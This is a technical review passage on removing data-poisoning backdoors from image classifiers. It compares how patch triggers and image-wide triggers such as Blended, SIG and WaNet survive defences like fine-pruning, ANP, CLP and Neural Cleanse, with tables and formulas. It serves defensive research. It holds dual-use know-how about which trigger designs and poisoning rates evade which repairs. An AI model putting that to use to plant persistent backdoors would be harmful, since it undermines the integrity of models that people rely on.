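Training runs with the same recipe can produce backdoors of different strengths, so testing only one model per attack can give misleading results. Xu and colleagues trained 11 models with BadNets, eight with Blended and five each with LF, FTrojanNN and Refool, using a different random seed for each model of an attack. FTrojanNN alters some of the image's spatial frequencies, which changes pixels across the whole image. Refool adds a faint reflection, like those in photographs taken through glass. The dataset, network and poisoning rate were the same as in the 2023 tests, and every victim model had an ASR of at least 90%.

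Each model then went through fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD separately, with a 5% tuning set and 100 epochs of training. To count as cleared, a run had to meet the 5% threshold and lose no more than 20 points of clean accuracy. The accuracy limit excludes defences that stop the trigger by ruining the model's accuracy. The three methods cleared all 33 BadNets runs, but only one of the 69 runs on the four image-wide attacks.

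None of the 24 runs on Blended succeeded, but fine-pruning came much closer than the other two methods. The average remaining ASR was 87.5% after fine-tuning, 67.6% after NAD and 13.0% after fine-pruning. All three count as failures under the 5% threshold, although an attacker who succeeds 13% of the time has lost most of the backdoor's value. The three methods also failed to remove the backdoor from any Blended model on CIFAR-100. Those results can't be compared with results for a patch trigger, because BadNets does not reach an ASR of 90% on that dataset even before a defence.

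Xu and colleagues ran more elaborate methods on the same BadNets and Blended models, and these also did worse on Blended.

| Method | What it does | BadNets models cleared | Blended models cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | trains further on clean images | 11 of 11 | 0 of 8 |
| Fine-pruning | removes quiet channels, then fine-tunes | 11 of 11 | 0 of 8 |
| NAD | imitates a fine-tuned copy | 11 of 11 | 0 of 8 |
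| ANP (Wu and Wang's pruning method) | removes neurons that are sensitive to small changes in their parameters | 11 of 11 | 6 of 8 |
| I-BAU | finds one image change that causes errors on many images, and trains against it | 11 of 11 | 5 of 8 |
| SAU | finds a separate harmful change for each image, and trains against it | 11 of 11 | 4 of 8 |
| Neural Cleanse | reconstructs a small trigger, and trains against it | 8 of 11 | 3 of 8 |

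The gap is clearly real for the first three methods, but for ANP it could be chance. If two of the 19 models failed at random, both would be Blended models about one time in six.

Results from three other methods are mixed. MCR, which picks a new model from a low-loss path between two trained ones, removed BadNets backdoors but not those from Blended, LF, FTrojanNN or Refool. CLP, which prunes channels without data, and NPD, which inserts a trained filtering layer, removed the backdoor from fewer than half of the BadNets models but at least half of the FTrojanNN models. Neither CLP nor NPD worked on most attacks at its standard settings, so their results are weak evidence that image-wide triggers are easier to remove.

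### Why SIG stands apart

The count of one in 69 leaves out SIG, which Xu and colleagues report separately. They compare each victim with a nearly identical model that has no working backdoor. There is no good comparison model for SIG, because its stripes can push even a model without a working backdoor towards the target class, with an ASR of up to 21%.

Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD each cleared SIG in four of five models. Including these 15 runs would raise the image-wide total from 1 of 69 to 13 of 84. Adding WaNet, an image-wide trigger that the same methods also clear, would raise it further.

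SIG may be easy to remove because it is a clean-label attack, which adds the trigger only to images that already belong to the target class. At 10% poisoning, every training image of that class has stripes. The backdoored models were 84.6% accurate on clean images, 9.25 points below the comparison models. A ten-class model would lose about that much accuracy if it misclassified nearly every clean image of one class.

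If so, the victim misclassifies many images in the tuning set. These images produce large gradients, which train the model to recognise the target class without the stripes. Accuracy did rise to 90.7% after fine-tuning. A Blended victim benefits little from this, because it already recognises clean images of every class.

### Neural Cleanse and small triggers

Some defences have an explicit preference for small triggers. The best-known is Neural Cleanse, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2019. For each class k, the defender searches for a mask m and a pattern p that make the model assign clean images to that class:

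$$\min_{m,\,p}\;\sum_i L\bigl(f((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot p),\,k\bigr)+\lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 .$$

Here f is the model, L is the cross-entropy loss and the $x_i$ are clean images. The last term is the sum of the mask's values multiplied by a penalty λ. In Xu and colleagues' version, λ rises when the current trigger works and falls when it does not, so the search settles near the smallest mask that works.

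The defender then compares the sizes of the ten masks. If one class needs a much smaller mask than the others, a backdoor probably targets that class. The defender divides the distance between that mask's size and the median by the typical distance from the median, and counts a score above 2 as a detection. After a detection, the defender stamps the reconstructed trigger on clean images, keeps their correct labels and trains the model on them. If no class stands out, the defender leaves the model unchanged.

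The values of a mask that fully covers a 3×3 patch add up to 9. The Blended trigger also fits the formula, with a mask value of 0.2 at each of the 1,024 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image. These values add up to 204.8, about 23 times as much. The search may find a smaller pattern that also works, but even then the target class may not stand out from the rest. WaNet does not fit the formula, because it warps the image, which changes the pixels of each image differently, and no fixed pattern can reproduce that.

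An error in Xu and colleagues' first implementation shows how much the mask size matters. The implementation could not produce a pattern as bright as the white BadNets patch, so the search compensated with a larger mask. This version detected nine of 14 backdoored models. The corrected version detected all 14, identified the right target class each time and left an average ASR of 0.8%. The correction also changed how λ was set, so the mask size may not account for the whole improvement.

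The 2023 results on CIFAR-10 mostly fit the small-trigger explanation. Neural Cleanse reduced the ASR of BadNets to 0.9%, though clean accuracy fell from 91.8% to 57.2%. For LF, SSBA, SIG and WaNet, the defence changed neither accuracy nor ASR, which suggests that it detected nothing and made no repair. It changed the model attacked with Blended, but ASR remained at 84%, no better than with plain fine-tuning.

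Other results do not fit the view that image-wide triggers are harder to remove. In the 2026 re-runs, Neural Cleanse cleared at least half of the LF models and at least half of the FTrojanNN models. On Tiny ImageNet, Zhu and colleagues found the reverse of the expected order, with Neural Cleanse leaving BadNets at 99.9% but reducing Blended to 0.04% and SSBA to 0.3%. How much of the image a trigger covers does not reliably predict whether Neural Cleanse will succeed, even though the method is biased toward small masks.

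### Shared features, many neurons and small weight changes

Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD do not reconstruct a trigger, so a preference for small masks cannot explain why they fail on Blended. One proposed reason is that an image-wide trigger shares features with ordinary images, so removing the backdoor damages the model's normal behaviour. Another is that the trigger's effect is spread over so many neurons that a limited repair leaves enough of them intact to keep the backdoor working.

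Neither Zhu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues tested these reasons directly. The closest measurement is from Zhang and colleagues, who found that the angle between backdoor and clean gradients differed by only six degrees between BadNets and Blended.

If image-wide backdoors shared more features with ordinary images or occupied many more neurons than patch backdoors, pruning them with ANP should reduce accuracy more. In the 2026 re-runs, ANP reduced accuracy by 6.5 points on BadNets and by between 6.3 and 7.0 points on Blended, LF, FTrojanNN and Refool. This indirect check is weak, because the benchmark allows ANP to lose at most a tenth of the model's accuracy, which limits how far the losses can differ.

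Zhu and colleagues measured how much fine-tuning changes the weights of a classifier backdoored with the Blended attack. The overall size of each neuron's weights hardly changed across the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer. The gradients were small, and they were no larger for the neurons that responded most to the trigger. They attribute this to the classifier's good fit to the clean images, which leaves fine-tuning little to correct.

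The small change in weights explains why fine-tuning is weak, but not why patches and overlays respond differently. Fine-tuning changed the weights by a similarly small amount in all ten attacks examined, including BadNets and WaNet, which it removes, so a small change is evidently enough to remove some backdoors.

Their pruning experiments support the idea that ordinary fine-tuning changes the parameters too little. Pruning alone left attack success rates at 97% for BadNets, 99% for Blended and nearly 100% for LF, and it lowered clean accuracy by 9 to 12 points. Fine-tuning the pruned models then reduced the success rates to 0.8%, 8.3% and 21.3%. Since the backdoors survived pruning, it may have helped mainly by making the model worse on clean images, which gives fine-tuning larger gradients. If this is right, fine-tuning on clean images can remove most of the Blended backdoor when it changes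 the parameters enough. FT-SAM, the method that Zhu and colleagues propose, is one way to produce larger changes.

### Differences other than extent

The 33 successes on BadNets all involve the same patch. Training 11 models shows that the result is repeatable for that trigger, but not whether it extends to other patches. In the 2023 tests, fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD all left the Input-aware patch above 10%.

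BadNets is also harder to plant than Blended. When Xu and colleagues lowered the poisoning rate to 1%, Blended still reached an ASR of 90% in all five models, while BadNets did so in none. If a model can learn a trigger from a tenth as many examples, it may learn that trigger more strongly at the usual rate, regardless of how much of the image the trigger covers. LF complicates this explanation, because it also failed to reach 90% at the lower rate but survived the defences at the higher one.

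The image-wide attacks that survived are also fainter at each pixel than a patch, and may change the image more in total. A direct test of extent, meaning how much of the image the trigger covers, would use one pattern and one training recipe, and gradually enlarge the mask from a corner to the whole picture. Enlarging the mask increases the total change if the change at each pixel is held constant, and makes the trigger fainter at each pixel if the total change is held constant. Running the test both ways would separate extent from strength, but neither Zhu and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues varied the mask.

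## The view that small patches are harder to remove

Most experiments in which image-wide triggers outlast patches poison 10% of the training images. At lower rates, patches can outlast image-wide triggers. Min, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Backdoor Purification through Feature Shift Tuning*, planted four backdoors in ResNet-18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, at poisoning rates from 0.5% to 20%. They then tried to remove the backdoors by fine-tuning every layer or by linear probing, which trains only the last layer. That layer turns the network's internal features into a score for each class.

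At rates of 10% and above, both repairs worked on BadNets, Blended and SSBA. Linear probing brought the ASR below 5% and lowered clean accuracy by at most 2.5 points. These results disagree with the 2026 re-runs, in which fine-tuning left Blended's ASR at 87.5% at a 10% rate. Larger steps may explain some of the difference, since Min and colleagues tried several learning rates, up to 0.03 for fine-tuning and 0.7 for the last layer.

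At 1% and 0.5%, linear probing removed nothing, and fine-tuning weakened the image-wide triggers more than the patches.

| Attack | Extent | Poisoning rate | ASR before | After linear probing | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 1% | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |
| BadNets | patch | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 99.1% |
| LC | patch | 1% | 99.2% | 100% | 94.8% |
| LC | patch | 0.5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
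| Blended | image-wide | 1% | 98.1% | 99.0% | 82.4% |
| Blended | image-wide | 0.5% | 92.5% | 93.7% | 76.0% |
| SSBA | image-wide | 1% | 79.5% | 82.4% | 30.2% |
| SSBA | image-wide | 0.5% | 50.2% | 51.7% | 12.7% |

The order is consistent with this view, but fine-tuning also failed on Blended, where the attack still succeeds about three times in four. SSBA's success rate fell furthest, but SSBA was also the weakest backdoor before fine-tuning. The table gives one figure per setting and doesn't show how much the results vary across training runs.

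The tuning set contained 1,000 images that Min and colleagues kept out of the victim's training data. A victim with about 94.5% clean accuracy would misclassify about 55 of them, so fine-tuning had errors to correct. Those corrections weakened Blended and hardly affected BadNets. This is consistent with the argument about silent neurons, but by the same argument BadNets should also survive at a 10% rate, where fine-tuning removed it.

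The BadNets patch also survived in one of the two 2026 set-ups mentioned earlier. When Xu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 models with 5% poisoning, BadNets still had an ASR of 37% after fine-tuning and 48% after NAD.

### Why training the last layer is not enough

Write φ(x) for the features that the earlier layers compute from an image x, and $w_k$ for the last layer's weights for class k. Leaving out the constant terms, the model prefers the target class t to another class j when

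$$(w_t-w_j)^{\top}\varphi(x)>0.$$

If a triggered image x′ has nearly the same features as a genuine image of the target class, any last layer that labels the genuine image correctly with some margin will also assign x′ to the target class. Training only the last layer therefore cannot separate the two images, so the earlier layers have to change.

Min and colleagues plotted the features of Blended models in two dimensions to see whether this happens. At 10% poisoning the triggered images formed a separate cluster, but at 1% they mixed with images of the target class. They call this mixing entanglement and blame it for the failures at low poisoning rates. The plots cover only Blended, so they cannot explain why BadNets survived fine-tuning better than Blended did.

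As a test, they replaced the last layer with random weights, froze it, and trained all the earlier layers, which forces the features to change. At 1% poisoning, the ASR fell to 3.2% for BadNets and 8.5% for Blended. At 0.5%, it fell to 7.4% and 6.5%. The large gap between these two triggers disappeared, although the ASR for LC, the other patch trigger, was still 65% at 1% poisoning and 22% at 0.5%. Their defence, FST, develops this idea.

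Other defences in the same experiments show how much the order depends on the set-up. A simplified version of FT-SAM left these attack success rates on CIFAR-10:

| Poisoning rate | BadNets | Blended |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0% | 40.8% |
| 1% | 23.7% | 14.6% |
| 0.5% | 43.0% | 29.3% |

Blended was harder to remove at the highest of these poisoning rates, and BadNets was harder at the two lower ones. I-BAU left Blended with the higher attack success rate at all three. On GTSRB, the set of German traffic signs, the patch was much easier to remove even at a 1% poisoning rate. ANP, I-BAU and the simplified FT-SAM all left BadNets with an attack success rate below 1% and Blended with one between 41% and 76%. A low poisoning rate is therefore not enough to make patches harder to remove than image-wide triggers.

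### Fine-pruning on Tiny-ImageNet

A low poisoning rate isn't necessary either. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, poisoned 10% of the training images and gave the defender 5% clean data. With a ResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet, every backdoor had an ASR above 99% before removal.

Their BadNets trigger was a picture of a sunflower instead of the usual checkerboard. The Trojan attack used a small sunflower with a transparent background. Two of the defences, RNP and TSBD, are new here. Both make a copy of the model unlearn clean images to locate backdoor neurons. RNP then prunes those neurons, while TSBD prunes some of their weights and fine-tunes the model. The table gives the ASR after each defence.

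| Defence | BadNets (patch) | Trojan (patch) | Input-aware (patch) | Blended (image-wide) | WaNet (image-wide) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-pruning | 99.9% | 99.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| FST | 30.5% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| FT-SAM | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| SAU | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 6.8% | 3.9% |
| CLP | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 9.5% | 0.6% |
| RNP | 0.1% | 0.0% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 51.7% |
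| TSBD | 29.3% | 0.2% | 83.9% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| ANP | 91.8% | 100% | 0.8% | 93.9% | 99.1% |

Fine-pruning shows the widest gap in favour of this view. It left both sunflower patches almost intact but nearly eliminated Blended and WaNet. It also reduced Lira, an attack that learns a faint image-wide trigger, to 0.3%. However, it removed Input-aware, the third patch, too. Clean accuracy fell by three to five points for every trigger.

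The other defences' results give little support for this view. FST did worst on BadNets, but it removed Trojan. SAU and CLP did worst on Blended, and RNP and TSBD did worst on WaNet. ANP failed on almost everything and reduced clean accuracy from about 62% to between 28% and 44%, so its results reflect poor settings more than any property of the triggers. FT-SAM removed every backdoor, and so did Iwahana and colleagues' method, which trains against a reconstructed shift in the network's features.

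The settings help explain the results in the fine-pruning row. Iwahana and colleagues pruned a fixed 20% of the neurons and then fine-tuned for 50 epochs. In the original 2018 experiments, the backdoor stopped working only after pruning removed at least 68% of a layer's channels. With so little pruning, the method is close to plain fine-tuning, which leaves silent neurons in place.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with earlier ones. Iwahana and colleagues also found that BadNets kept 100% attack success on CIFAR-10 after fine-pruning, whereas the 2026 re-runs removed the backdoor from all 11 BadNets models at the same poisoning rate. Zhang and colleagues had reported attack success of only 1.5% after fine-pruning. Iwahana and colleagues reused their code and sunflower trigger, so the choice of patch cannot explain the difference between those two studies.

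### Fine-tuning can bring a patch backdoor back

In another experiment, Iwahana and colleagues measured the effects of pruning and fine-tuning separately. They pruned the neurons that their method identified as part of the backdoor, measured the ASR, then fine-tuned the model on clean images and measured the ASR again.

| Attack | Extent | CIFAR-10, pruned | CIFAR-10, then fine-tuned | GTSRB, pruned | GTSRB, then fine-tuned |
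|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | patch | 37.7% | 100% | 0.3% | 98.8% |
| Trojan | patch | 69.9% | 97.9% | 45.7% | 99.2% |
| Input-aware | patch | 0.3% | 1.5% | 31.1% | 11.9% |
| Blended | image-wide | 43.6% | 41.6% | 56.1% | 81.1% |
| WaNet | image-wide | 37.0% | 20.2% | 70.0% | 47.0% |
| Lira | image-wide | 87.6% | 26.0% | 6.5% | 14.0% |

Fine-tuning on clean, correctly labelled images restored both sunflower backdoors almost completely on both datasets, but it lowered the ASR of the image-wide triggers in four of six cases. This contrast is better evidence for the view than the fine-pruning row, because it shows how fine-tuning affects each trigger after the same pruning procedure. The sunflower backdoors probably returned because the pruned network had lost some clean accuracy, and the quickest way to regain it was to rebuild features close to the old ones, including those that the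 trigger uses. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, the ASR of both patches stayed below 0.4% after fine-tuning.

If fine-tuning is particularly bad at removing patch backdoors, methods that only prune should do better on them. RNP's results on the two smaller datasets are consistent with this. It left BadNets at 7% and Blended at 89% on CIFAR-10, and at 3% and 84% on GTSRB. The earlier argument from gradients predicts the same difference.

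### Different repairs for compact and diffuse triggers

Arazzi and Nocera (2026), in *LoRA as Oracle*, build the distinction into the defence itself. They use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a weight matrix W and trains only a small correction,

$$W' = W+\alpha BA,$$

where α is a fixed scale and B and A are two thin matrices. With their setting, the product BA has rank 8, so a repair changes 8,000 to 16,000 parameters instead of millions. The procedure has four steps:

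1. Generate artificial images for each class and train a small correction on them. A class that needs only a small, well-aligned correction is a likely backdoor target, because the model has already learned a shortcut to it.
2. Reconstruct a trigger for the suspected class in the manner of Neural Cleanse, and keep the smallest mask from three attempts.
3. If the mask is compact, unlearn the reconstructed trigger as Neural Cleanse does, using 2,000 clean images and training only the correction.
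4. If the mask is large and diffuse, treat the reconstruction as a failure and briefly fine-tune on clean images instead.

About 71% of their settings produced a compact mask. Step 4 depends on the claim that an image-wide trigger has to use features that clean images also activate, so ordinary training overwrites it. A patch can use its own features and needs explicit unlearning.

The treatment depends on the size of the reconstructed mask, not on whether the attack is classed as a patch or an image-wide trigger. Arazzi and Nocera group blends with patches as triggers they expect to reconstruct, and give warps such as WaNet as the example of an input-wide trigger. But they also call Blended diffuse, and trace some of their worst results to Blended and WaNet models whose reconstructed masks were not compact.

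They tested the unlearning step at 20% poisoning on four architectures. The average ASR that remained was:

| Dataset | BadNets | Blended | WaNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 18.5% | 48.5% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26.8% | 13.6% | 31.6% |
| GTSRB | 7.2% | 3.2% | 18.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 46.1% | 7.3% | 17.7% |

BadNets kept a higher average ASR than Blended on three of the four datasets, but the results varied widely, with a standard deviation of 36 points for BadNets on CIFAR-10. Across individual combinations of dataset and architecture, BadNets had the higher ASR in nine and Blended in seven. CIFAR-100 was the only dataset on which BadNets had the higher ASR for every architecture, while Blended had the higher ASR for every architecture on MNIST. These figures come from unlearning alone, so they do not show whether brief clean fine-tuning removes diffuse triggers.

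The evidence for that claim comes from attacks designed to defeat the defence. Arazzi and Nocera trained backdoors with an extra penalty that kept the network's features for the target class close to those of a clean model. A trigger had to spread out to escape reconstruction, and fine-tuning on clean data could then usually erase it. The exception was a stealthy trigger covering the full image. During removal, its attack success rate (ASR) kept swinging between 0% and 100% from one epoch to the next. Arazzi and Nocera could find an epoch at which the backdoor was gone, but a defender without the trigger cannot measure its ASR to choose that epoch.

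This exception is hard to explain under the theory. The attacker designed the backdoor's features to resemble clean ones, and if that resemblance made a backdoor easy to overwrite, this one should have been among the easiest to remove.

### Two conclusions from the same overlap

Researchers on both sides agree that image-wide triggers share features with clean images. Arazzi and Nocera argue that this overlap lets fine-tuning on clean images affect the backdoor. Abbasi and colleagues argue instead that blended triggers are harder to mitigate because they resemble natural variation in the data, and that a repair designed for compact patches may miss them. Min and colleagues' fine-tuning results favour the view that patches are harder to remove, but their explanation, that entanglement with clean features protects a backdoor, fits the opposite view.

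Arazzi and Nocera also make the opposite argument when they discuss Narcissus, a clean-label attack with a full-image trigger. Standard defences that removed it reduced clean accuracy by 18 to 76 points, which Arazzi and Nocera attribute to overwriting features needed to classify clean images. Some of that loss has another cause, because two of those defences, NAD and I-BAU, reduced accuracy by 20 to 31 points on average in models without a backdoor.

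One argument concerns how strongly training on clean images changes the model's response to the trigger, and the other concerns how much clean accuracy depends on the parameters that produce that response. Sharing features could increase both. Fine-tuning would then weaken an overlay sooner than a patch, but removing the overlay completely would lower clean accuracy more than removing the patch completely.

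To show that overlap helps the defender, researchers would need to compare patch and image-wide backdoors with the same initial ASR. They could take one small fine-tuning step on clean images and record how far the target class's score falls on triggered images. If overlap helps, the score should fall further for image-wide triggers, and the models with the largest falls should lose their backdoors first. Whether the score rises or falls matters as much as the size of the change, since fine-tuning restored the sunflower backdoors instead of weakening them. Zhang and colleagues came close to this test by measuring gradient angles, but the angles hardly differ between BadNets and the two image-wide triggers.

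To show that overlap protects the backdoor, researchers would have to measure how much accuracy the model loses when the backdoor is completely removed. If they have the real trigger, they can rank neurons by how much their activation changes when the trigger appears, prune them in that order, and record clean accuracy when the ASR reaches 5%. Using the real trigger lets them distinguish a backdoor whose removal greatly reduces accuracy from one that the defence failed to find. Running the same pruning on a matching model without a backdoor would show how much of the loss comes from the pruning itself.

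## The view that removing the right neurons works for every trigger

Other researchers argue that the form of the trigger need not matter, because every backdoor must rely on some neurons to make the classifier predict the target label, and removing those neurons removes the backdoor. Wu and Wang write that their pruning method lowers the attack success rate "no matter what the trigger looks like".

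The claim is that a limited set of neurons carries the backdoor and that a defender can find them without having the trigger. Fine-pruning selects neurons that are barely active on clean images, so it fails when the backdoor uses active ones. Later methods select neurons that are unusually sensitive, either to small changes in their own parameters or to small changes in the image.

### Adversarial Neuron Pruning

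Wu and Wang developed Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) from an experiment on three ResNet-18 classifiers for CIFAR-10, one clean, one backdoored with BadNets and one backdoored with Input-aware. They multiplied each neuron's weights by 1 + δ and its bias by 1 + ξ, with δ and ξ both between −ε and ε, and searched for the values that most increased the loss on clean images. At the same ε, the backdoored models always made more errors than the clean one, and they assigned most of the misclassified images to the attacker's target class even though no image contained a trigger.

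Wu and Wang explain this by supposing that a neuron that detects the trigger is dormant on clean images and that the disturbance wakes it. Suppose such a neuron receives a weighted input of 1.0 and has a bias of −1.2. The sum is −0.2, so ReLU gives zero. With ε = 0.4, the worst-case change produces

$$(1+0.4)\times 1.0+(1-0.4)\times(-1.2)=0.68,$$

and the neuron now pushes a clean image towards the target class. This lets ANP reach some neurons that get no gradient from fine-tuning. But if the weighted input and the bias are both negative, no positive factors can make their sum positive, and the neuron wakes only if disturbances in earlier layers change its input.

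To turn this into a repair, ANP gives every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 that multiplies its weights. The masks start at 1, and the defender trains only them, to minimise

$$\alpha\,L(m\odot w,\;b)\;+\;(1-\alpha)\max_{\delta,\,\xi\,\in[-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n}L\bigl((m+\delta)\odot w,\;(1+\xi)\odot b\bigr).$$

Here w and b are the model's weights and biases, n is the number of neurons and L is the loss on clean images. The first term keeps the masked model accurate. The second is its loss under the worst disturbance of its neurons, which falls when the masks shrink the neurons that an adversary could exploit. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2, so the worst case gets four times the weight of ordinary accuracy. The procedure runs as follows:

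1. Take a batch of clean images and draw random starting values for δ and ξ.
2. Move every δ and ξ by ε in the direction that raises the loss, and clip the results to the range from −ε to ε.
3. Take one gradient step on the masks to lower the combined loss, and clip them to the range from 0 to 1.
4. After 2,000 rounds, set every mask below 0.2 to 0 and every other mask to 1.

Batch normalisation rescales each channel's output to a standard range, which can cancel out a change to the weights and bias. In networks that use it, ANP therefore disturbs the scale and shift applied after normalisation, and applies the mask only to the scale. A ResNet-18 has 4,810 neurons but about 11 million parameters, and Wu and Wang attribute ANP's ability to work with only 500 clean images to this difference.

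The last step removes a neuron with a mask of 0.19 but restores one with a mask of 0.21 to full strength. Steps 1 to 3 train the masks without testing the pruned model, so the pruned model may work poorly even if the masks worked well in training.

The original results, averaged over five runs on CIFAR-10, strongly favoured the method.

| Attack | ASR before | After fine-tuning | After fine-pruning | After ANP | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after ANP |
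|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 11.7% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 93.7% | 90.2% |
| Blended | 100% | 47.2% | 65.4% | 0.5% | 94.8% | 93.4% |
| SIG | 94.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 93.6% | 93.4% |

The Blended row is the informative one, because the simpler repairs left about half or more of that backdoor in place. The SIG row adds little, since all three methods removed that backdoor. Removing the patch backdoor reduced accuracy the most, by 3.5 points compared with 1.4 for Blended. One would expect the opposite if image-wide backdoors were more entangled with ordinary features.

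The worst-case term makes the masks differ between neurons. When Wu and Wang trained the masks for accuracy alone, no mask came close to zero. However, they varied ε and the number of search steps per round against the Blended attack, and found that the search for the worst case can also be too strong.

| Limit ε | Search steps | Neurons cut | ASR | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.2% | 93.6% |
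| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.9% | 92.7% |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.5% | 93.4% |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.3% | 94.3% |

The last setting cut the most neurons but left nearly a third of the attack's success. Wu and Wang attribute this to a strong search making so many neurons look suspicious that the backdoor neurons no longer stand out. That setting also gave the highest clean accuracy of the four, so a defender who compared them by accuracy would have chosen it.

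### Channel Lipschitzness Pruning

ANP needs clean images to measure sensitivity. In *Data-free Backdoor Removal based on Channel Lipschitzness*, Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2022) estimate it directly from the weights. A trigger changes the image only slightly but must change the output of some channels a lot, so those channels must strongly amplify changes.

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio between a change in its output and the change in its input that caused it. For a channel deep in a network the exact value is hard to compute, but an upper bound is easy:

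$$\text{Lip}\bigl(F_k^{(l)}\bigr)\;\le\;\sigma\bigl(W_k^{(l)}\bigr)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}\sigma\bigl(W^{(i)}\bigr).$$

Here $F_k^{(l)}$ is the function from the image to channel k of layer l, $W_k^{(l)}$ contains that channel's weights, and σ is the spectral norm, the most that a matrix can stretch any input. ReLU never stretches anything, so it adds no factor. The product over earlier layers is the same for every channel in a layer. To compare those channels, Channel Lipschitzness Pruning (CLP) therefore needs only $\sigma(W_k^{(l)})$, with any batch normalisation folded into the weights. It removes every channel whose value exceeds

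$$\mu^{(l)}+u\,s^{(l)},$$

where μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the values in that layer, and u is the only setting. Zheng and colleagues use u = 3 on CIFAR-10.

An invented layer of 16 channels shows how the rule works. Five channels have the value 0.9, five have 1.0, five have 1.1, and the one that detects the trigger has 2.0. The mean is 1.06 and the standard deviation is 0.25, which gives

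$$1.06+3\times 0.25\approx 1.83.$$

CLP removes the channel at 2.0 and keeps the rest. If the backdoor instead uses two channels at 2.0, with the second replacing a channel at 1.0, the mean rises to 1.13 and the standard deviation to 0.34. The cut-off then moves to about 2.15, so CLP keeps both backdoor channels.

The second case illustrates a general limit. If a share p of a layer's channels have one high value and the rest have one lower value, the high ones lie $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ standard deviations above the mean. This exceeds 3 only when p is below 10%. CLP at its usual threshold of 3 standard deviations therefore depends on the backdoor being concentrated in few channels, and it would miss all the channels of a trigger that used more than a tenth of the layer equally. If image-wide triggers spread over many neurons, as some researchers suggest, CLP should have trouble with them.

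Channels that detect large, faint triggers can also look more ordinary because these triggers have a greater Euclidean size. For a trigger of size 2.6, like the 3×3 patch calculated earlier, to move a channel's output by 10 units, the channel's Lipschitz constant must be at least 3.8. The minimum is only 2.3 for the blend, which has size 4.4, and 1.6 for the sine wave, which has size 6.1.

This difficulty did not appear in the original tests, which used 10% poisoning and a ResNet-18. CLP left BadNets at 1.4%, LC at 2.8%, Blended at 1.9% and WaNet at 0.6%. The highest figure was 9.9%, for the Input-aware patch. Clean accuracy fell by 0.7 points on average, and the repair took under three seconds on an ordinary processor. Zheng and colleagues did not test SIG, which should be the hardest of these triggers for CLP if the argument from size is right.

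They checked the link between high bounds and backdoor channels only on a BadNets model. They measured how much each channel's output changed when the real trigger patch appeared, and most of the channels with extreme changes also had abnormally high bounds. For image-wide triggers, the evidence for the link is that the pruning worked, which is less direct.

The trigger's intended effect can matter more than how much of the image it covers. Zheng and colleagues also tested an all-to-all version of BadNets, in which the trigger is still a patch but shifts every image to the next class instead of to a single target. ANP left the attack success rate at 86%, while CLP reduced it to 1.1%.

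The values of u that work for CLP depend on the attack, the architecture and the dataset. Against Blended, any u from 3 to 5 worked about equally well, but the range that worked against LC was much narrower. The best value for the VGG-16 network was about 9, which would not work on other architectures, and Zheng and colleagues raised u to 5 for Tiny ImageNet. A defender with no images cannot check whether a value has ruined clean accuracy. In the 2026 re-runs, CLP at its standard setting removed the backdoor from fewer than half of the BadNets models.

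### Soft masks and fused models

A hard cut forces a choice between keeping a neuron and losing it. Karim, Al Arafat and colleagues (2024), in *Augmented Neural Fine-Tuning for Efficient Backdoor Purification*, avoid that choice with Neural Fine-Tuning (NFT), which trains masks between 0 and 1 and leaves them at whatever values they reach. It also replaces ANP's search for the worst disturbance with MixUp, which blends two clean images and their labels in the same proportion λ:

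$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

The defender trains the masks to predict the blended labels. To protect the model's accuracy, a penalty keeps the masks close to 1, and each layer has a minimum mask value, $a\,e^{-cl}$ for layer l, which falls with depth. Karim and colleagues' best setting against the LIRA attack was a = 0.8 and c = 0.5. With these values, a mask cannot fall below about 0.49 in the first layer but can reach 0.07 in the fifth. Early layers therefore change little, and most of the repair happens deeper in the network.

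Karim and colleagues justify MixUp with a proof for networks with two classes. Under simplifying assumptions, the MixUp loss is at least as large as the loss on triggered images with their correct labels, as long as the trigger is small enough. Lowering the MixUp loss should therefore lower the loss on triggered images too. But the MixUp loss cannot reach zero, because the best possible prediction for an even blend of a cat and a truck is 50% for each, which gives a loss of log 2, or about 0.69. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee that even perfect training removes the backdoor completely.

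Karim and colleagues tested NFT and ANP on the same CIFAR-10 models and gave each method 1% clean data. NFT did well on BadNets, Blended and SIG.

| Attack | ASR after ANP | ASR after NFT | Accuracy lost to ANP | Accuracy lost to NFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 4.9% | 1.7% | 7.0 points | 2.1 points |
| Blended | 4.8% | 0.3% | 6.5 points | 0.9 points |
| SIG | 1.0% | 0.1% | 6.7 points | 1.5 points |

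After NFT was applied on ImageNet, the same three attacks succeeded between 2.9% and 3.8% of the time. The patch did not survive less often than the image-wide triggers under either method. However, ANP lowered accuracy on BadNets by twice as much as in the original experiments, and on Blended by nearly five times as much.

MixUp may contribute less than its role in the theory suggests. In tests with very small tuning sets, removing it raised the attack success rate by only about six points, so most of the defense's effect came from training the masks. Li and colleagues had also found that their Blended attack still had a 99% success rate after ordinary fine-tuning with MixUp.

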